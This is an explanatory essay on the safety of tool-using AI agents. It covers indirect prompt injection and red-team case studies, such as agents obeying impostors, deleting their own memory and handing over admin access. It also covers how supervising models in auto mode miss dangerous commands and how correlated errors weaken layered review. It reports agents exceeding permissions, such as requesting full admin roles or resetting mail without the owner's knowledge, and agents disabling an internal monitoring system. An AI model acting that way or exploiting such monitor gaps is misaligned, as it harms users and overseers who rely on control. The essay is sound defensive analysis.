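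Similar products can differ widely in how much control they allow. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries on by itself once it has a request. Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four ran autonomously without one. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Twelve products either didn't monitor usage or only notified users when they hit a usage limit.

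Developers disclose even less about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about external testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on testing and risks) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model can't substitute for one, because it leaves out the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

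When an entry is blank, the developer may still have run tests, but the public can't check. The researchers worked from documents and demos without testing the agents, and only four of the developers they contacted gave substantive comments. Shi and DiFranzo found a similar imbalance in 63 research papers and technical documents. They could clearly see tool use in 40 of the documents, points where someone could intervene in 6, and ways to recover from a mistake in 2. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with unusually detailed descriptions, so a more typical sample might well look worse.

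An outsider may need information from both the company that provides a platform and the customer that builds an agent on it to learn how independently the agent works. For example, businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents from templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer can't inspect how the model behaves. HubSpot requires approval of actions by default, but customers can change that setting, and agents that start automatically can run without approval.

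## How do tools limit and redirect an agent?

An agent perceives and acts only through its tools, but its user usually wrote neither the tools nor the text they return. Tools can therefore mislead an agent, or make it serve someone else's purposes, even when the user's request was clear.

### What happens in a tool call

The model chooses a tool from the descriptions that the harness supplies, normally without seeing the tools' code. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research, points out that an attacker who plants or alters a description can steer the agent to a malicious tool. A description written in good faith can also mislead. If a Git tool's description read "removes unused branches" but omitted that the tool works on the shared server, an agent asked to tidy local branches could easily pick it.

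The model then writes a call, which *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes as the name of an operation and a set of parameters. The harness sends the call to a service, which checks whether the accompanying credentials permit the operation and either acts or refuses. The service usually has no access to the conversation, so it can check whether a login is allowed to delete branches but not whether the user wanted these branches deleted.

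An agent uses the result of each tool call as evidence when it chooses its next step. Nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance, so one bad result early on can change everything that follows.

Tools can introduce three kinds of failure, which need different remedies. A tool may return false information, be able to do more than the task needs, or return text that contains someone else's instructions.

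### False results

An agent can sometimes catch a false result. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mira that tried to download a research paper and received a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. Mira opened the file, found that the website had sent a test to tell humans from robots, and got the paper from another address. It could catch the problem because the file was implausibly small and another tool could open it.

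A tool's result can also be true and still mislead. Ash, another agent in the same study, had no tool for deleting an email that contained a password. When a researcher pressed it to find a way, it eventually reset the mail program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. The reset had worked, but only on that machine. Ash hadn't checked the mail provider's server, and its owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

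False results are hardest to catch when they look normal and come from the agent's only source. If a faulty booking tool returns "no seats left", an agent with no other access to the airline has no reason to doubt it.

### More power than the task needs

Ash's reset is also an example of excessive power. The agent lacked a narrow tool for deleting one message, but it had a shell that could disable its whole email account. Taking away a narrow tool doesn't make an agent safer if a broad one remains. Ash asked for confirmation before the reset, but only from the researcher who wanted the email gone. Its owner knew nothing about the reset and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

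Agents can also give themselves or others too much access. Anthropic reports that when someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and a supervising model blocked it. Such a role does no damage by itself, but it increases the damage a later mistake can do. Security engineers have long held that a program should have only the permissions its task requires, and the usual remedy is to limit an agent's permissions before it starts.

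### Someone else's instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the agent places text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and the model treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling an AI screening system to approve the application. The tool that fetches the CV can redirect the agent even though it returns the document accurately.

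Security researchers explain this through an older problem, the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a company that rented out time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to write there. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and it had no way to indicate which it was using.

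*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the condition as one in which the user lacks access to a resource, but the agent has access and uses it for the user. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary database could ask an agent with access to look up a salary. Prompt injection makes the problem worse because the agent can end up acting for someone who isn't a user of the system at all.

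*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user permitted only reading, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can verify who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. This case differs from that of Hardy's compiler, which followed fixed rules and received an explicit file name. The outcome depends on how a model responds to a prompt, the request is buried in ordinary content, and the authority has passed from the user through the orchestrator to the subagent.

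Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file. Each token both identified its file and authorized writing to it. The compiler could then be trusted to use the company's token for statistics and the user's for debugging output. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that nobody can trust a language model in this way, because instructions and data reach it through the same channel and a stranger's text competes with the user's. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that developers will ever fully fix the problem.

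Both therefore recommend limiting what a confused agent can do. David C favours a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't make payments. The drawback is that it also couldn't pay a genuine invoice without help from a person or a separate system.

### How often injections succeed

Measured success rates run from zero to over 90%, and much of the difference comes from how hard the attacker tries.

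*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final message showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an agent asked to check for urgent email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

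An attack's success rate per attempt understates the danger from someone who can keep trying. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic figures showing that an attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 5 rises from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it reaches 20.0% within 15 attempts.

Prompt injections succeed far more often when attackers revise them after each failure. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real web pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read. The injections worked on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When software revised each failed injection based on the agent's response and tried again, the average success rate rose to 79%, and the highest was 95%.

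In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex on 72 injection scenarios, running each one ten times. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation but did not see the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review check the agent's actions automatically, while the other two modes tested do not.

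| Model | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, average | Bypass permissions | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Automatic review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without review, so the absence of successful attacks on them with review is due more to the models than to the review.

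The results also don't prove that the attacks can't work. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attempts were not all independent because they included repeats of the same scenario. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Its attacks were tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the models under test. Given Chen and colleagues' results, the lack of adaptation is the most serious omission. The comparison with OpenAI is also dated. A new version of Auto-review came out shortly before Anthropic published the results, and OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than Sol.

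The evaluation counted only drastic outcomes, but an attacker may want something subtler. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested injections that aim for an action close to the user's own task. On one set of agent tasks, attackers got GPT-5.6 Sol to take a related but incorrect action 32.4% of the time within three attempts, compared with 5.7% for a related harmful action. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 7.5% and 2.8%. For example, injected text could make a coding agent delete the wrong branch, and the user might well think it was an ordinary mistake.

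Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Later in August, Willison reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had bypassed auto mode, though by a method that did not rely on the model following planted instructions.

Tools also appear to be the weak point in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol worked about 0.05% of the time when typed directly into the chat, but 3.77% when hidden in content that an agent processed.

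### When people other than the owner give orders

Benchmarks fix in advance who the user is and where the attack will appear. Shapira and colleagues instead gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to try to break six agents running in a live laboratory. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory, access to Discord and an unrestricted shell, in some cases with administrator rights. It could also rewrite its own instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's owner had set it up, but other people could message it too.

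The agents often obeyed whoever wrote to them. Mira and another agent, Doug, ran file commands for a researcher with no authority over them and complied with most requests that didn't look harmful. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the contents of nine unrelated messages. Another agent refused a request for a Social Security number contained in an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email, because it reacted to the wording of the request and not to whether the person was entitled to the information.

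A correct tool result can still mislead an agent, as happened when a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account number was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access. Discord reported the display name correctly in both channels, but the name was weak evidence of identity because any user can change theirs.

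People could also give an agent orders through a document. One researcher persuaded Ash to keep a link to a set of rules that the researcher could still edit. Later changes to the rules led Ash to remove people from the chat server and try to make other agents shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

The agents resisted other attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and another refused to alter stored emails directly even though it had the technical access. Doug refused a request to move a file, but Mira, which ran on the same model, complied. The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for examples and didn't record every failed attempt. The harness was also at an early stage, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. But one successful attack is enough to show that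 an agent with these tools may fail to recognize whose orders count. Shapira and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves and who else its actions affect.

### Is the agent responsible for what its tools return?

After the billing file was lost, Hardy asked who was to blame. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, since it had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead looks for responsibility with whoever accepts a result.

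The argument rests on promise theory, which studies how independent parts of a system cooperate. Each part can make promises only about its own behaviour. A supplier can offer a service but can't make anyone use it, so the final choice belongs to the receiver. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle. By "AI agent" Burgess means the wrapper around the model, roughly the harness, and treats the model and the tools as outside suppliers. Responsibility then moves around the loop:

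1. The wrapper sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model is responsible for accepting the task and for how it responds.
2. The wrapper receives the model's recommendation and is responsible for acting on it, however bad it is.
3. The tool receives the wrapper's request and is responsible for allowing access.
4. The wrapper receives the tool's result and is responsible for accepting it. If the result is false, the wrapper has a duty to reject it.

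Burgess gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the whole arrangement.

This principle usefully prevents a company whose agent acts on a wrong price from simply blaming the price service, because the company chose that service and could have compared it with another. The principle also suits Mira's failed download, where the agent inspected what it had received and went elsewhere. But it does not identify one responsible party. In the invoice example, the orchestrator accepted the stranger's text, the subagent accepted the assignment and the payment service accepted the call. Burgess acknowledges that a complicated case will more likely end in a compromise among several parties than with one party taking all the blame.

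An agent can't reliably fulfill a duty to reject false results if it can't check them. Suppose the Git server had returned a wrong date that made a branch in daily use seem two years old, and the subagent had no other record of who was using it. The subagent couldn't have distinguished the wrong date from a true one. To fulfill the duty, it would have had to reject every date, which would have kept it from doing its job.

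A defender of the principle could reply that the subagent was still free not to delete anything. That is a good reply, but it changes the agent's duty from detecting falsehoods to avoiding irreversible actions based on a single source it can't check. An agent can follow that rule only if someone has built it in, or has provided a second source or a way to ask colleagues. The people who chose the agent's tools and permissions made those decisions, so they bear much of the responsibility.

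Burgess allows for exceptions. Negligent operation can shift the blame, providers remain responsible for serious bugs, and investigators should ask whether a system's makers promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise. With these exceptions, however, a component's place in the chain no longer determines who is responsible. The principle is more convincing as a way to find the points where someone could have refused. The legal duties of component suppliers are a separate matter.

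Even a careful check cannot settle a doubt if it relies on the source being doubted. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents suspected a trick, asked the Discord account for confirmation, and accepted its answer as proof. They then treated each other's agreement as further support. They were right about the trick, but an impostor using the Discord account would have given the same answer. Neither agent had a trusted way to reach its owner outside the accounts in question.

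When incoming text contains an injection, the agent relies on the model to reject text it has already read. Chen and colleagues found that some models could identify an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection during a task. A separate check on incoming text can help, but it will also reject some harmless text. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model in Chen and colleagues' detection test, wrongly flagged about one in seven harmless pages.

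## Does a supervising model keep an agent under control?

In Anthropic's tests, the supervising model that approves commands in place of the user in Claude Code caught many more dangerous commands than people did, but it still missed 11% in one test and 17% in another. It may also miss the same problems as the agent it checks.

### Why developers replace human approval

People stop reading approval prompts when they see too many of them. Claude Code can show its user dozens or hundreds a day. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

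Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. The comparison is imperfect, since a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have also at some point bypassed permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A sandbox can protect users without permission prompts, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and an agent that needs the network can't be fully isolated. For many users, the realistic alternative to a supervising model is no review at all.

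Anthropic also has a commercial reason, since an agent that doesn't wait for its user gets more done. The company reports that business customers who adopted automatic review complete about 25% more code changes.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode reviews the agent's actions automatically, but the harness first sorts them and lets some go ahead without review. Claude can read and search files, and do anything the user has allowed through a narrow rule. The harness ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any program. Claude can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later.

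The supervising model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it receives the same material again and reasons before deciding.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the second check to the quick filter cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, because it cleared some that the filter had rightly flagged.

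The supervising model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions, and a separate filter scans these results. As a result, the supervising model often can't tell where the agent got its information. In the branch example, it would see "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the names and dates that Git returned. Anthropic has since added some context. For example, the supervising model now sees the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

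Anthropic instructs the supervising model to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The model has more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. Customers can edit these rules and list the systems they trust.

When the supervising model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if it is running without a user interface. This safeguard counts only blocked actions, so if the supervising model wrongly allows the branch deletion, Claude Code does not alert the user.

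### How often the supervising model is wrong

The 0.4% figure comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the supervising model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The model was better at working out what a command would do than at judging whether the agent had the authority to run it. Deciding whether to allow the branch deletion requires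 the same judgement about authority.

In August, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

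The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A programmer looking after a company's live database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The gap is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the exact figures may differ in ordinary work.

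Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among those that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by another model.

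Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but objects that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous commands agents attempt. The testers let through nearly eight times the share that auto mode did. If people responded to automatic review by giving their agents enough extra work that the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as before.

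Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched the checks off, but arguably worse for someone who actually read every command.

Using both kinds of review would have helped very little in the August study. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had also approved 110 of those, so a tired person checking whatever the model let through would have caught only six.

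### When two reviewers miss the same cases

A second reviewer helps only if it catches commands that the first one misses. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous commands and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them. The first reviewer lets 100 through. If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, so 10 commands get past both. If both reviewers miss the same commands, all 100 get through.

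Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a general formula. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each reviewer misses 10% of the commands and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of the commands get past both reviewers, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

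The same reasoning applies to an agent and its supervising model. The supervising model is needed only when the agent has made a mistake, and if the two tend to make the same mistakes, that is when it is least reliable. In March, auto mode's supervising model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same model family as the agents it checked.

### How similar are models' mistakes?

Most measurements of whether models make the same mistakes come from exam questions and labelling tasks, where matching wrong answers are easy to spot. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

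Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance given each model's accuracy. Although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

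Models also tend to favour answers from models like themselves. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this favouritism in four older model families, controlling for answer quality, and found that each family gave its own members an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. More than half of the verdicts also flipped when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

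Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

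A majority vote of models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, is more encouraging. Its panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. The study also measured how much a change of model family helps. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Putting those values into the formula gives a rough idea of what they would mean for two reviewers that each miss 10% of dangerous commands:

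| The two reviewers | Correlation | Missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| Models from different families | 0.34 | 41 |
| Models from the same family | 0.53 | 58 |
| Always wrong on the same cases | 1 | 100 |

On these figures, a supervising model from another family would help but would still fall well short of an independent reviewer. Averages also hide large differences between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined cases where at least one of two models answered a difficult science question wrongly. The share of these cases in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. A developer would therefore need to test the particular agent and supervising model together.

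None of these studies measured the approval of agents' actions, and Anthropic's tests don't provide the missing evidence. In the August experiment, the vendor planted the dangerous commands, so the test couldn't show whether the supervising model overlooks the mistakes Claude tends to make. The 52 actions from March were Claude's own, but the sample contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it leaves out any mistake that looked harmless to Claude, the employee and everyone who checked later.

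### Grading an auditor's independence

Auditors traditionally count as independent if they have no compromising interests in the organisation they audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this isn't enough when an AI system is the auditor or is being audited. Their protocol grades independence from 0 to 3 on three questions.

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review their own work | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
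| What components do they share? | The same model, tools and hosting | No shared AI component, with fixed programs or models from several vendors doing the checks |
| Who could falsify the evidence? | The agent, because the evidence is its own account | Not even the provider could do so undetected, short of breaking the secure hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the audited company's own model to read the agent's own reports, the audit gets a 0. An auditor who won't disclose which model they use can get at most 1 on the second question.

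The protocol is meant for audits, but its questions also apply to a supervising model. Auto mode would be hard to give an overall grade above 1, because Anthropic supplies the agent, the supervising model and the harness that passes information between them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the protocol with an agent that checks a company's invoices. In one setup, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They calculate that this audit would uncover and report only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, even counting only the types of fault that show up in those logs. They chose the values behind this figure, including the assumption that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

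The calculation is more useful for comparing setups. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's model family finds 8.9% of the faults in the worst case, while an internal team with a different model and tamper-proof records finds 51.6%. If the assumptions are even roughly right, a company gains little protection by hiring outsiders who use the same model family.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the grading. The internal team gets a 1 because it answers to the company it audits. A setup with a 2 on every question gets a higher grade but finds only 45.8% in the worst case. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

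### Who supervises the supervisor?

If a supervising model can be wrong, a second model could check its decisions, and a third could check the second. This chain of checks has no natural end, and correlated errors make each extra model less useful than the last. A panel of *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent models, which never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 on one set of sentences. At that level, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

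The last check in the chain therefore has to be something other than another similar model. It could be a fixed rule. For example, a Git server could refuse to delete any branch changed in the past month, however the agent interpreted "clean up". But a rule covers only what its author anticipated, and this one would not protect important work that a colleague had left untouched for six weeks.

The chain can also end with a person. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, AI systems may gather evidence, but a named human with the authority to refuse must sign the final opinion. Someone who signs one audit opinion, or reviews a sample of the supervising model's decisions each week, has far fewer decisions to make than someone who clicks through a hundred prompts a day. That should reduce the approval fatigue seen in the August testers, but the August study doesn't show whether people would do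 this kind of review well.

The regress also appears inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Agents can also interfere with the systems meant to monitor them. In *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, Rao (2026) reported OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had disabled parts of its internal monitoring.

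### When the developer supplies the check

A user's click on "approve" is at least some evidence that a person accepted the command, even if they barely read it. In auto mode, a model from the agent's own developer makes that decision. Anthropic writes the default rules, measures the error rates and decides which of them to publish. The user or employer can change the rules or turn the mode off, but they can't easily check whether the supervising model works as well as Anthropic reports.

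A good argument for leaving the check with the developer is that Anthropic can see failures across many customers and fix them for everyone. It also let outsiders test one such fix. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with made-up cases and shared some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the supervising model, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is evidence of improvement, although the public learned of it from Anthropic.

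In October, METR, an outside organisation, assessed Anthropic's wider safety work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developer didn't intend. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

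They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders may therefore need more than a developer's public account to judge its supervision. The finding concerns how Anthropic monitors its models in general, so it doesn't show that auto mode's published error rates are wrong.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more internal data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It also judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly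 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR concluded the public report understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates.

Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more freedom. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

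Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's standard that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it uses access and computing credits that AI companies provide, and Anthropic chose it as an evaluator. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, METR would miss the top grade for control, which requires a third party to appoint the auditor.

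METR's reviews concern catastrophic risks and aren't meant to explain to the colleagues who lost their branches why a supervising model allowed that command.

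## What happens to a user's authority when an agent delegates to subagents?

The supervising model that allowed the branch deletion was reviewing a subagent that worked from an assignment written by the orchestrator and had never received a message from the user. The user's request did grant some authority, but most of the information about its limits was gone by the time Git ran the command.

### From "clean up" to "delete"

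The request loses something at every step, both on the way down the chain and on the way back:

| Step | Message | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | "Clean up old branches" | Limits the user took for granted, such as leaving colleagues' work alone |
| Orchestrator to subagent | "Delete old branches from the repository" | The user's own words and the earlier conversation about local branches |
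| Subagent to Git | A command to delete every match | Any sign that "old" was a guess based on names |
| Subagent to orchestrator | "Removed the old branches" | The list of branches |
| Orchestrator to user | "The job is done" | The fact that the deletion happened on the shared server |

The user asked for a cleanup without stating its limits, because a human colleague would have known them. The orchestrator inferred that the user wanted a deletion covering the whole repository. That may have been a reasonable guess, but the subagent received it as an instruction, with no sign that it was a guess.

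*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from Reid and colleagues' institute, warns that an orchestrator's mistakes affect every agent below it because those agents generally can't see the full task. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, attributes part of the problem to how subagents are given work. The connection between orchestrator and subagent is "fundamentally a prompt", so the result depends on how well the orchestrator words it.

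The alternative is a form with fixed fields that software can check. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate sentence about the trip, but the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the booking agent would stop and ask about the departure airport and cabin class because those fields would be empty.

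A form for the branch cleanup could include a field for "local or remote". This would help only if the orchestrator left the field blank when the user hadn't specified, instead of guessing "remote". Some businesses avoid the problem by passing the customer's entire original request to the next agent. Reid and colleagues found this in tightly limited systems, where usually only one agent is active at a time. Doing the same with a coding agent would lose some of the benefit of starting each subagent with a short, uncluttered prompt.

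### An agent's choice arrives as an order

Language models treat the user's messages as instructions to follow. A subagent has no human user of its own, so the harness puts the orchestrator's assignment where the user's message would go. Anthropic explains that tasks therefore "look fully authorized" from inside the subagent. To the subagent, the orchestrator's decision to delete branches has the same authority as a decision by the user.

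This can happen even when nobody attacks the system or lies, the orchestrator is trying to help, and the subagent follows its instructions perfectly. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The confused deputy problem can therefore arise between two agents. In some systems, an agent that lacks a permission can start a new agent that has it.

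The substitution can also mislead the supervising model, which checks the user's messages for permission. Inside the subagent, the "user's message" is the orchestrator's assignment. If the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete old branches, the subagent's delete command matches that instruction, so the orchestrator's choice counts as evidence of the user's permission.

Anthropic added a check at the hand-over for this reason. When the orchestrator tries to start a subagent, the supervising model can compare the assignment with what the user typed and block it. At that point, it is still clear that an instruction like "delete old branches from the repository" came from the orchestrator rather than the user.

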